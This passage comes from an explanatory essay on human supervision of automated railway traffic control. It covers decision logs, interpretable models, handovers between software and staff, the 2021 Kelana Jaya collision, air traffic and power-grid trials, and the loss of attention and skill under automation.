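A record of what the supervisor's screen showed is important for investigating why nobody intervened. The danger may seem obvious to investigators who can see the real train positions, but the supervisor may have been looking at a green flag. The log also has to include decisions to wait. If a train stands for 40 minutes because the software repeatedly decides not to let it leave, a log of route requests alone would omit those decisions.

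Logs can reveal patterns that an explanation of a single decision cannot, such as the system nearly always holding the same company's trains when the choice is close. An infrastructure manager that must treat train operators equally would want to know this. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but, like Article 14, it does not apply directly to railway traffic control.

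### Whether to use only interpretable models

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), argue that important decisions should come only from models that people can read. In Rudin's view, an explanation added to a black box afterwards is in effect a second, simpler model of it. She reasoned that if this second model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate when the data are well structured.

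Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the railway supplier Alstom, reach a similar conclusion about safety-related railway software. They think the only safe way to ensure trustworthy explanations at present is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree or a linear regression.

Simple models can perform worse, however. In the simulation of a crowded Italian line described earlier, first come, first served caused considerably more delay than optimisation did. Rudin's claim about accuracy may not carry over to rescheduling, where each decision changes the conflicts that follow. A railway that allowed only short, readable rules might have to accept more delay.

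People may also misunderstand a readable model or miss its mistakes. Automatic route setting follows written rules, yet experienced signallers differed widely on whether they could predict it. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, but seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

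Optimisers fall between interpretable models and black boxes, because engineers can read each constraint and penalty but nobody can follow how thousands of them interact. Rudin objects that an explanation produced separately from a model can misrepresent what the model does. That objection applies to feature weights used to explain a learned policy, but not to solving the problem again with the order of the trains reversed, because the same model then produces both the decision and the explanation.

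This is a reason to use an optimiser rather than a learned policy to decide the order of trains, unless the policy performs much better. A railway can use machine learning to speed up the optimiser's calculation, as DB InfraGO does. The optimiser still chooses the order, so the supervisor can find out how much worse the other order would be.

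## Handing control from the system to people and back

Sometimes correcting single decisions is not enough, and people have to take over a whole area. Staff can plan a handover, for example before engineering work closes half a station. The system can also prompt a handover, or the supervisor can request one, while the software is still running, perhaps because traffic has gone beyond what the software was designed to handle. A failure can force a handover without notice, and may also disable the software that shows the supervisor where the trains are.

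### From the warning to the transfer

Suppose lightning disables train detection in several sections around the hypothetical junction during the morning peak. The interlocking treats these sections as occupied, and the planning software cannot determine which of them contain trains.

The software first has to detect that it is outside its design limits. It could count the track sections where sensors detect a train but the forecast has none. If the threshold is too high, the software keeps planning with false train positions, but a threshold that is too low lets one faulty sensor trigger a handover.

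The system then warns the supervisor, stating the area and the reason. The warning may come too late, or the supervisor may miss it among the alarms that the same lightning strike set off.

While the supervisor responds, the system holds traffic in a stable state by sending trains to platforms they can still reach and letting no others enter the area. It can do this only until the platforms are full. If a train approaches every 5 minutes and the area has four free platforms, that takes 20 minutes. The next train has to wait outside, where it may block a neighbouring area.

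Next, the supervisor needs to understand the situation. A complete list of trains and faults may take too long to read, while a short summary may omit a crucial fact. Either can be out of date by the time the supervisor acts on it.

The supervisor then confirms the takeover. Pressing a button does not show that the supervisor knows what they are taking over. They could also have to state the boundaries of the area and which trains are on hold, much as drivers repeat a spoken authority back to the signaller.

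Finally, control passes to the supervisor at a moment that both the system and the supervisor have on record. If the system stops too early, nobody is setting routes, and if it continues too long, its requests may conflict with the supervisor's. The hold should stay in place until the confirmation arrives, so that no train is released without it.

Staff can start these steps half an hour early if the handover is planned, but they have only minutes if it is requested. If it is forced, their only warning may be a frozen screen.

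### What the supervisor needs to know

| Information | What can happen without it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Train positions, with the age of each report | The supervisor plans around a train that has moved | Detection equipment, drivers |
| Commitments already made, such as locked routes and train orders agreed with the next area | The interlocking refuses a route, or the next area expects a different train | Interlocking, planning software |
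| Failed equipment | Trains keep heading for a failed signal | Fault reports, signallers |
| Staff on the track, and what protects them | Somebody lifts the protection too early | Signallers' records |
| Agreements made by telephone | A train leaves although a colleague has promised to hold it | Notes and memory |

Telephone agreements are the hardest to pass on, because the system has no record of them unless somebody enters them. Staff at an automated desk may see little reason to do that while the software is working well.

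For forced handovers, the railway could save a snapshot of the other items every minute on separate equipment. The supervisor would still have to check the snapshot before moving anything, because a train at 120 km/h covers 2 kilometres in a minute.

### The collision on the Kelana Jaya line

On 24 May 2021, two trains collided on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya metro line, where trains normally run without drivers. A committee investigated the collision for Malaysia's transport ministry, and the minister presented its findings on 10 June. Mohsen (2021) reports the sequence of events in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*.

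Train 40 had two on-board computers that communicated with the control centre. One failed at 6:26 p.m., so staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under the other computer's automatic control. At 8:13 p.m. the second computer failed too. The train stopped, as it was designed to, in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

The control centre then sent a driver to take Train 40 manually to Dang Wangi station, beyond Kampung Baru, where staff could return it to automatic mode. He drove the wrong way, towards KLCC, where Train 81 was waiting with 213 passengers behind a manual route reservation that protected Train 40. The wait lasted about ten minutes, according to Malay Mail (2021). The control centre lifted the reservation without verifying that Train 40 was back in automatic mode, and Train 81 set off towards it. They collided at 8:33 p.m., 20 minutes after the second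 failure. Sixty-four people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

The driver should have reported the numbers of the track sections he passed. He did not, and the controllers did not ask for them. The minister said that conditions in the tunnel might have made the numbers hard to identify. Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) adds that the driver had difficulty communicating with the control centre.

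The automatic equipment had worked as intended up to 8:13 p.m., including the stop. The failure was in the exchange of information between the people who had replaced it. One section number would have given the train's position, and a second would have given its direction. The control centre could have required both numbers, and later a confirmation of automatic mode, before the reservation was lifted.

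The committee made 23 recommendations, five of them due within three months, according to Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021). Selangor Journal also reported that the committee's head said there should have been a checklist and that this type of failure seldom happens. By September, the operator was sending two drivers on every manual run in a tunnel, one of them as safety and compliance officer, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021). Sixteen of the 23 measures were complete by May 2022, according to The Star's *All short and medium-term LRT improvements already implemented, says Transport Ministry* (2022).

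A second person in the cab makes a wrong turn or a missing report less likely. But if the control centre can still lift the reservation based on a message, a misunderstanding could have the same result as either error.

### Returning control to the system

The trains in Kuala Lumpur collided while staff were trying to return one of them to automatic mode. Returning a whole control area to automatic control carries a similar risk because people may assume that the system has information it lacks. After an hour of manual control, the software has no record of agreements made by telephone and may have no record of points that staff secured by hand.

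The system should therefore first plan without sending requests, while the supervisor keeps control and compares the plan with the real situation. If the plan routes a train over the secured points, the supervisor can correct the data before it causes harm. The supervisor need not worry about a different train order, provided the plan is based on the right facts.

Control can then return one part of the area at a time, with any holds that people have placed staying in force. The conditions for returning control should be stricter than those for giving it up. If the system hands over when five sections have failed and resumes when the number drops to four, one unreliable detector could switch control back and forth repeatedly. Resuming only when the number has dropped to one, and after 15 quiet minutes, would prevent this.

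### Why people get the hardest traffic

Software hands over the situations it cannot handle, so the supervisor tends to take over when traffic is difficult to manage. Several failures at once are more likely than one to exceed the software's design limits. An optimiser is more likely to run out of computing time when there are many conflicts, and the learned method that Castagna and colleagues tested also did worse in heavy traffic. The supervisor also takes over without having made the decisions that led to the situation, and may be out of practice.

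Having fewer people at the desk makes this worse. Suppose three dispatchers used to run an area, and each solved 15 conflicts an hour at 3 minutes per conflict, which took 45 minutes. If one supervisor now watches the whole area and the system hands all of it over, the area's 45 conflicts an hour need 135 minutes of work. The supervisor can solve at most 20 of them in that hour. The other 25 wait, and the trains involved cause further conflicts.

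Working faster would not solve the problem, because much of the job is talking to other people. *Use case specification and requirement specification for disruption management* (Pietranera, Esposito and colleagues, 2024), written for a European railway project, states that many operators handle a critical event together and have to communicate with one another and with emergency services. One supervisor cannot hold three telephone conversations at once. Colleagues can come to help, but they need a briefing, which at first only the supervisor can give.

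A railway that reduces its dispatching staff therefore has to keep enough qualified people within reach or limit how much the system can hand over at once. It could also reduce traffic during a handover to a level the people present can manage.

### Trials with a digital air traffic controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested shared control in simulated air traffic. Its results are relevant to railways because Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decision-making in railways, air traffic and electricity grids and found railways and air traffic the most similar. However, an air traffic controller cannot stop an aircraft to gain time to think, as a railway controller can with a train, and this difference matters a great deal for handovers.

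*The Automation Evolves in CWP* (2022) proposed a digital co-controller that would take over simple tasks from a single human controller. *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, describes a later version in which the digital controller gives instructions directly to the aircraft it can handle, while a person guides the others in the same airspace and oversees the digital controller. When asked about complex situations, participants in the study said they preferred to guide the aircraft themselves because they did not expect the digital controller to handle such situations.

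In simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's specified maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* says that European controllers took part and that traffic flowed safely and efficiently. Both are short announcements by the developer, and neither gives results for a failure of the digital controller.

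Such a failure would be the real test of a handover, because the person would take over more traffic than the sector is supposed to carry. Böhm and colleagues report that a single controller with assistance tools had handled up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity in earlier simulations. A failure at 125% would leave one person with more than one and a half times that traffic. A railway that made the same gain in capacity would need a plan for removing the extra trains after a failure.

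Böhm and colleagues also measured how people responded to requests from the digital controller. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts looked at a picture of a traffic situation, heard a tone and dealt with a request on a second display. When they looked back at the picture, something in it had changed. The study compared two designs, one based on traditional flight strips and one that repeated the radar picture with the proposed solution.

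| | Flight strips | Separate radar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with the request | 19.6 s | 18.9 s |
| Changes in the main picture that participants noticed | 67% | 63% |
| Average time to notice a change | 13.7 s | 13.6 s |

Participants missed about a third of the changes after spending less than 20 seconds on another task. The share they noticed varied from 38% to 100% depending on the scenario and design, partly because some changes were easier to see. With only ten participants, the small differences between the designs mean little. Participants wanted the information built into the main display, which would also suit a railway supervisor who has to watch trains while reading a handover message.

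The nineteen-second figure does not measure how long it takes to take over an area, because each participant answered one prepared request about a still picture, with no traffic moving. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements from a railway traffic control desk, so a railway would have to run its own simulator trials. It should plan for the slowest qualified supervisor rather than the average one, because takeover times can vary widely. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car.

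### How a system can recognise its limits

Engineers can specify some limits in advance, such as the maximum number of failed sections or the maximum age of the latest position report. An optimiser can also report that it found no acceptable plan in the time allowed. Comparing forecasts with what happens can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. If trains repeatedly take nine minutes over a section forecast to take four, something is wrong there, even if the software has no data on the cause.

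For a learned policy, engineers can train several neural networks separately and compare their choices. If the networks disagree, the situation may be unlike those in training. However, the networks may all have learned from the same simulator and share its mistakes. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and other data. Groups of networks did best overall, but every method's estimates got worse as the data became less like the training data. The estimates are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, when a supervisor most needs them. They also cannot reflect facts missing from the system's inputs, such as the freight train's reserved path or smoke in a tunnel.

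False warnings are another difficulty. Software that checks its limits every minute and wrongly warns in 1% of ordinary minutes would give about five false warnings in an eight-hour shift. If a handover is needed once in ten shifts, the supervisor receives nearly 50 false warnings for each real one and may stop taking them seriously.

### The power-grid alarm competition

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition designed around this problem. Its 100 participants submitted agents to run a simulated electricity grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An opposing program disconnected a power line about once a day at unpredictable times. An agent failed if part of the grid lost power.

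Agents could warn an imaginary operator that they were likely to fail. Each warning had to name one of three areas of the grid and used one point of an "attention budget". The budget held at most three points and recovered by 1.5 points a day, so an agent that warned constantly soon ran out of warnings.

A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. It earned the most points at 35 minutes, which the organisers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. A warning that named the wrong area earned a third less. An agent that avoided failure received 100 points for that week, and one that failed without a valid warning lost 200. Warnings made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

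The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. Their warnings mostly named the wrong area. The winner sent 0.63 warnings a day on average, or roughly 80 over the whole evaluation, so most were not followed by a failure within the hour. Its last warning before each of the three failures it missed came 10 minutes ahead, just too late to count. In such cases, the grid often collapsed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line.

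The organisers also tried a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is disconnected and another is overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when combined with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 when combined with an agent that tried to correct problems. When they extended the rule to simulate the loss of each vulnerable line in advance, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

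The more capable agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved many of the problems that the rule treated as signs of failure. The rule therefore produced unnecessary warnings, and the remaining failures had more complex causes. Better rescheduling software may similarly lead to fewer handovers on a railway, but with less obvious signs beforehand. Simulating the next failure would still be worthwhile. Traffic management software could calculate what would happen if each critical set of points failed, and warn while there is still a workable plan.

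The competition measured when warnings came, but no real operator received them, so we cannot tell from it whether a person with 35 minutes' notice would have saved the grid. A railway conflict may also leave only a few minutes to respond.

### Fallback plans that need no immediate action

Because some failures give no useful warning, the railway also needs a plan that works while nobody responds. The system can keep one ready by checking, before it requests each route, that every train would still have somewhere suitable to wait if planning stopped at that moment. For example, it would not send a train into a single-track tunnel until a platform was free at the far end. This reduces capacity somewhat, because trains sometimes wait when they could have moved closer together.

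Separate, simpler software has to carry out the holding plan, because the planner may be what has failed. Automatic route setting could do this. The planner would send it an updated plan every minute and keep sending messages to confirm that the planner is still running. If these messages stopped for 30 seconds, the simpler software would guide the trains to their waiting places and neighbouring areas would stop sending more trains. The interlocking would check every route as usual.

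For longer failures, the railway can prepare a reduced timetable that runs on fixed rules. Running a train every 15 minutes instead of every 5 causes far fewer conflicts and gives the supervisor more time to call in colleagues. Passengers get a third of the usual service, but they can still plan around it.

A backup can fail because it lacks data that the main system had. This happened in Hong Kong in 2019, when two trains collided during a test of a new signalling system. EMSD, the government department responsible for railway safety, found that after control switched to a standby computer, a programming error left that computer without the data for a crossover at Central station. The train protection then failed to keep the two trains from entering the crossover at the same time. Engineers need to test the switch to a backup with trains where their paths could conflict, such as near a crossover,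 and compare the data in the main and backup systems before and after the switch.

Holding trains also becomes less safe with time. On a hot day, passengers on a crowded train without power may force the doors and climb down onto the track. The railway has to set a time limit for each place where trains are held, perhaps an hour at a platform but only a few minutes in a tunnel. It also has to have enough staff at their desks before the shortest limit runs out.

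## Attention and skill under automation

To take over an area, a supervisor has to know what the trains are doing and how to decide their order. Automation can weaken both this awareness and this skill. A supervisor who watches a reliable system notices less and loses track of the traffic within a shift. Skill at ordering trains declines over months and years when supervisors no longer do it themselves, and new colleagues never learn it.

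### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation affects operators' attention and skill. It covers process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

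Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

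The operator also needs time to build a picture of the current situation, and an operator who has to take over at once does not have that time. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge thought it was impossible to monitor an automated system well, although the task seems easy. Nobody can watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If the railway or plant installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

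Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) concluded that the person who takes over from an automated system should be more skilled than average, because something has already gone wrong. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since they give operators the least practice.

### Noticing what rarely happens

The half-hour limit comes from laboratory studies. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the figure hardly changed after that. This decline is serious if the missed event is a train heading for a smoke-filled tunnel, but it is far from making monitoring impossible.

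A railway supervisor may have several minutes to notice a bad decision on the screen, while Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice a double step. But the observers knew exactly what to look for, whereas the supervisor has to recognise a decision that looks normal and is wrong for a reason the display may not show.

Other work also competes for the supervisor's attention. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had students do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The students noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Students who only had to watch the engines noticed nearly all the failures. A supervisor who is on the telephone while a dependable system runs the trains is in much the same position as the students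 who did the flight tasks while the system's reliability stayed constant.

Monitoring also creates a high workload for anyone who does it properly, and people perform best when their workload is neither too high nor too low, according to a paper published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022).

### Signallers at three levels of automation

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) showed that automation helps signallers, in one of the few experiments with railway professionals. The experiment tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, on the signal box's training simulator.

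Each signaller ran the same half hour of the timetable three times. In one run, he set every route by hand. In another, he could preset routes that the equipment repeated for each arriving train, but he had to change them for any train going elsewhere. In the third, he worked with automatic route setting. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable.

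| | By hand | Preset routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance score, whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

With automatic route setting, the signallers had less to do and kept closer to the timetable than when they worked by hand. Their scores also varied less from person to person. When the platform closed, their workload doubled, the steepest rise of the three, probably because they had to get involved in the traffic again. Their workload was still lower than it had been under manual control before any disruption. The software kept setting routes in the rest of the area while they dealt with the platform.

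Signallers scored nearly as well with preset routes as with automatic route setting. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with preset routes.

The last row of the table could indicate fading attention, but posture is a crude measure. Balfe and colleagues think signallers sit back deliberately to regulate their workload, and that watching this way helps them stay aware of what the software is doing. The time spent sitting back varied greatly between individuals. The experiment did not measure what the signallers knew about the traffic, and 15 minutes of normal running is too short to test for the decline that Mackworth found. It also shows nothing about how skill changes over the years, since it had six participants who already knew the area well.

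### Whether controllers keep the picture

Researchers call a controller's mental picture of the traffic *situation awareness*. Its most widely used definition is perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulator without warning, hiding the screens and asking the controller questions about the traffic.

Lo (2020), in *Gaming Simulation and Human Factors in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, describes such a test at the Dutch control centre in Zwolle. Nine traffic controllers, averaging 15 years in the job, each watched two 35-minute scenarios. Delays were minor and the software set the planned routes, so the controllers mostly monitored. The questions were multiple choice, for example which of three trains would leave Zwolle first.

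The controllers answered 44% of the questions correctly in the first scenario and 37% in the second. If the published examples are typical, each question had three or four possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 25% to 33%. Yet the controllers rated their own awareness at more than 3 out of 4, an expert observer rated it higher still, and about 99% of the trains were punctual.

Lo takes the results as evidence that experienced controllers have *implicit* awareness, which they can use but not put into words. Controllers with more years on the railway tended to answer fewer questions correctly. In the first scenario, they also did worse on simple facts (37%) than on questions that required understanding (65%), although understanding should depend on knowing the facts. *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?* (Lo, Sehic and colleagues, 2016) reports similar patterns in a larger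 study of 20 controllers dealing with disrupted traffic at another control centre.

Another possible explanation for the Zwolle results, which Lo does not rule out, is that the controllers knew little about the traffic because they were only monitoring it. Punctuality would not reveal this, because the delays were so small that the trains ran well without much help. The relationship with experience was not statistically significant in such a small group, and the factual questions may have been harder. No controller ran the same traffic by hand, so the test cannot show whether automation lowered the scores. Even so, a railway should not rely on supervisors' own ratings of how well they know the traffic.

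Studies that make the comparison come from other fields. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2001 that 18 air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored aircraft than when they controlled them. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select decisions, and supervised autonomy goes well beyond that point.

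### Automated driving and the people in the control centre

The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of skill and vigilance among the risks of railway automation. The report, written for the research programme Europe's Rail as number D32.4, covers trains that run automatically under a driver's supervision (GoA 2).

The paper's warnings about boredom, fading skill and slow reactions concern drivers and are based on earlier research, an analysis of drivers' tasks on a Swedish line, and drivers' comments after a simulation. None of this work measured a loss of skill.

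The simulation took place in Utrecht, with seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers, who replan traffic over a larger area. They worked through the same delays and disruptions first with conventional trains and then with automatically driven ones. The drivers' workload barely changed. With delayed trains, the traffic controllers' average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3. With more serious disruptions, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

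The increase occurred even though participants said the second round was easier because they already knew the scenarios. Dressler and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between the new trains and the existing traffic management system. The trains followed the planned times closely, so the network controllers had to replan trains that traffic controllers would otherwise have handled locally. The existing system did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so the researchers could not analyse performance.

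Automating one part of a railway can therefore create work for people in another part. The simulation does not show what happens to controllers when software takes over their decisions, because the controllers in the simulation still made every decision themselves.

### How skill fades

Aviation offers the best evidence on skill, because airline pilots have worked with highly automated aircraft for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, although many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. How well they kept these skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed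 the automation.

Manual skill can also decline under automation. In a study published in 2016 by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann, 126 pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice affected their precision more than long experience did.

Dispatching is almost entirely the kind of work that Casner's pilots found hard. A broader 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results and also found that performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations. Someone who was average at the end of training would then rank in the bottom tenth of the original group. Learning a skill well beyond the minimum slows the loss, so an experienced dispatcher would probably decline less.

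Skill may fade within months even among people who keep doing the job. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the AI only assisted the doctors, but the study is one of the few with measurements from real work.

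No comparable study seems to have followed dispatchers for years before and after automation. Today's automatic route setting may preserve skill fairly well, because signallers still deal with much of the disruption. In *Understanding is key*, the trust study described earlier, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson recorded signallers intervening 9% of the time, about 43 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A system that also handled disruption would take away much of this practice.

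New staff are a separate problem because they never learned to dispatch trains manually. If 5% of a control centre's staff retire each year and the railway replaces them, then fifteen years after automation, three-quarters of the staff will never have dispatched trains without it. A trial in the first few years would miss this problem because nearly all the staff would still be former dispatchers.

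### What dispatchers know that is not in the data

Some knowledge that nobody has written down would disappear. Researchers have found it mainly by observing work in control rooms. A 2001 study by Emilie Roth, Nicolas Malsch and Jordan Multer, based on observation and interviews, found that American dispatchers listened to radio conversations not meant for them. They did this because a driver's talk with a maintenance crew might reveal a delay before any system showed it.

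Christian Heath and Paul Luff's 1992 study used video recordings from a London Underground control room. Controllers who were rearranging the service talked through the changes half aloud. Colleagues at the same desk overheard them and began telling passengers without being asked. This exchange did not appear in the timetable or the train positions, and Heath and Luff had to watch the recordings repeatedly to see how it worked.

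Asking dispatchers how they reason has limits. Steenhuisen (2009, cited by Lo) found in an ethnographic study that Dutch controllers had difficulty explaining their reasoning and did not explore the consequences of different options in depth. Charles (2014) studied British signallers at work to identify their replanning strategies, so that designers could support them.

People find it easier to name facts that are wrong in the data. In the discussions after the Utrecht simulation, controllers said they sometimes found trains planned at 100 km/h whose rolling stock is limited to 80 km/h. They also know that the time a movable bridge stays open varies, which makes the plan uncertain. A railway can put such facts into the data. It could automatically check every planned speed against the rolling stock's limit, so controllers would no longer need to remember the problem.

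These studies show that dispatchers use such knowledge, but they don't measure how many minutes of delay it saves. Some of it may be wrong; for example, a dispatcher may hold trains for a connection that passengers stopped using years ago. To find out how useful this knowledge is, a railway could record the reason for each intervention and compare the outcome with a simulation of the system's original plan.

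Automation can prevent dispatchers from acquiring knowledge as well as cause them to forget it. Dispatchers learn how long a particular yard takes to clear a track by repeatedly telephoning to ask. If the software decides without these calls, the next supervisor has no reason to make them and loses this way of learning.

### Manual operation at set times

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that a period of manual control can restore attention. People who had ten minutes of it in the middle of a simulated flight noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. The evidence on skill is less direct, but the pilots' results suggest that recent practice matters.

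Some operators insist on manual control anyway. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to it.

The extra staff time needed for manual control depends on how much the railway has already cut its staff. In the handover example, an area with 45 conflicts an hour needed three dispatchers, and one supervisor now watches it. Running the whole area by hand for one hour of an eight-hour shift would require two colleagues to join the supervisor for that hour, adding a quarter to the staff hours. The supervisor could instead run a third of the area alone, which would take 45 minutes of the hour and leave 15 for watching the rest.

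Working by hand would also reduce punctuality. In the London simulator, punctuality scores were 10 percentage points lower with manual working than with automatic route setting. If that difference carried over, one manual hour in eight would lower the average by a little over 1 point. Much of the difference may come from the time it takes to set routes by hand, so the supervisor could decide the order of trains and let the software set the routes.

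Practising manual control in light traffic may not prepare controllers for a signal failure, but doing so during a failure delays the most passengers. Managers who have justified the system by its savings will be tempted to cut the hours set aside for manual practice. Dressler and colleagues describe a similar conflict over automatic driving, whose benefits depend on drivers using it.

### Simulator training

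A simulator lets people practise handling serious disruptions without delaying anyone. Bainbridge thought that a simple simulator was enough for learning how a process behaves, and that only practising fast, precise reactions required a realistic one. Dispatching requires judgement more than quick reactions, so a railway could run many exercises on ordinary computers.

Familiar exercises only partly prepare people for surprises. In 2013, Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had practised. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it had in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when it came as a surprise. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots, half with predictable exercises and half with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group handled a surprise at the end better.

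A railway should vary its training exercises and not tell supervisors the fault in advance. It can base the exercises on real disruptions recorded in its decision logs, including the telephone calls. No trainer can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but supervisors can practise working out what is wrong from incomplete information.

The time and expense of simulator training are fairly easy to plan for. Four days a year take up about 2% of a supervisor's roughly 210 working days. The railway also has to pay for trainers and for keeping the simulator's track layout and timetable up to date. The training doesn't disrupt train service. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly dispatchers lose the skill, so it is unknown whether four days are enough.

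### Sharing the decisions

People also stay in practice if they continue to make some of the real decisions. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined support this, since awareness suffered most when the automation made the decision. The London simulator results support it too, because preset routes brought most of the improvement in performance while signallers still decided where trains should go.

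Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for the Swiss and German railways, argue that AI systems must preserve human skills. They propose *co-learning*, in which the person and the system learn from each other as they work. They acknowledge that real examples are limited, so co-learning is still a research goal.

If the software handles all the routine conflicts and passes the hard ones to people, they face the hardest traffic without having learned from easier cases. A better division of work would give each person a mix of routine and hard conflicts, perhaps every conflict at one station.

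Sharing decisions between people and software limits how far staffing can be reduced, because people can decide only so many conflicts an hour. It may also make trains somewhat less punctual where the software would have chosen better, though in other cases the person will have information the software lacks.

### Asking for a human plan first

The system can prompt the supervisor for a plan before it shows its own. As described earlier, people who must commit to an answer first are less likely to accept wrong advice. They may also remember more. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke reported in 2006 that students who had tried to recall a text remembered 56% of it a week later, compared with 42% for students who had reread it. However, remembering a text is very different from dispatching trains, and no study appears to have tested the method on dispatchers over months.

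Computer assistance can also make overall performance worse, as it did in a 1980 experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's answer added to their work.

The railway should therefore use the method sparingly. At a desk with five conflicts an hour on an ordinary day, the system could ask the supervisor for one plan an hour. At 3 minutes each, eight plans take 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This preserves only a fraction of the old practice, since a dispatcher who used to solve 15 conflicts an hour made 120 decisions in a shift. The system should keep to its own deadline whether or not the supervisor's plan arrives, so that no train waits for the exercise. Afterwards, it can show how the two plans differ and how much delay each would have caused, which gives the supervisor the feedback that Bainbridge considered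 essential for learning.

### Limiting the area per supervisor

A smaller area leaves fewer trains to track and more time to think about each one. Railways already have methods for planning such limits. Research Excellence Framework's *Advances and Applications in Rail Human Factors* describes British tools for assessing signallers' workload, which railways have used to plan staffing. Lo, Sehic and Meijer's *Balancing organizational and academic research* (2019) describes a Dutch simulator study of how the geographical division of work affects what a team of controllers knows about the traffic.

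Such methods need adapting to supervised autonomy. A tool that adds up signallers' tasks may rate a desk as easy when the software does nearly everything, even if its supervisor could never take over the area.

Making a supervisor's area small enough to manage during a disruption leaves less to hold their attention on ordinary days. If an area has 40 conflicts an hour during a disruption and five otherwise, halving it gives the supervisor a manageable 20 during the disruption but only two or three at other times. The railway could combine two areas in quiet periods and split them when a disruption starts, but it would then need a second qualified person nearby.

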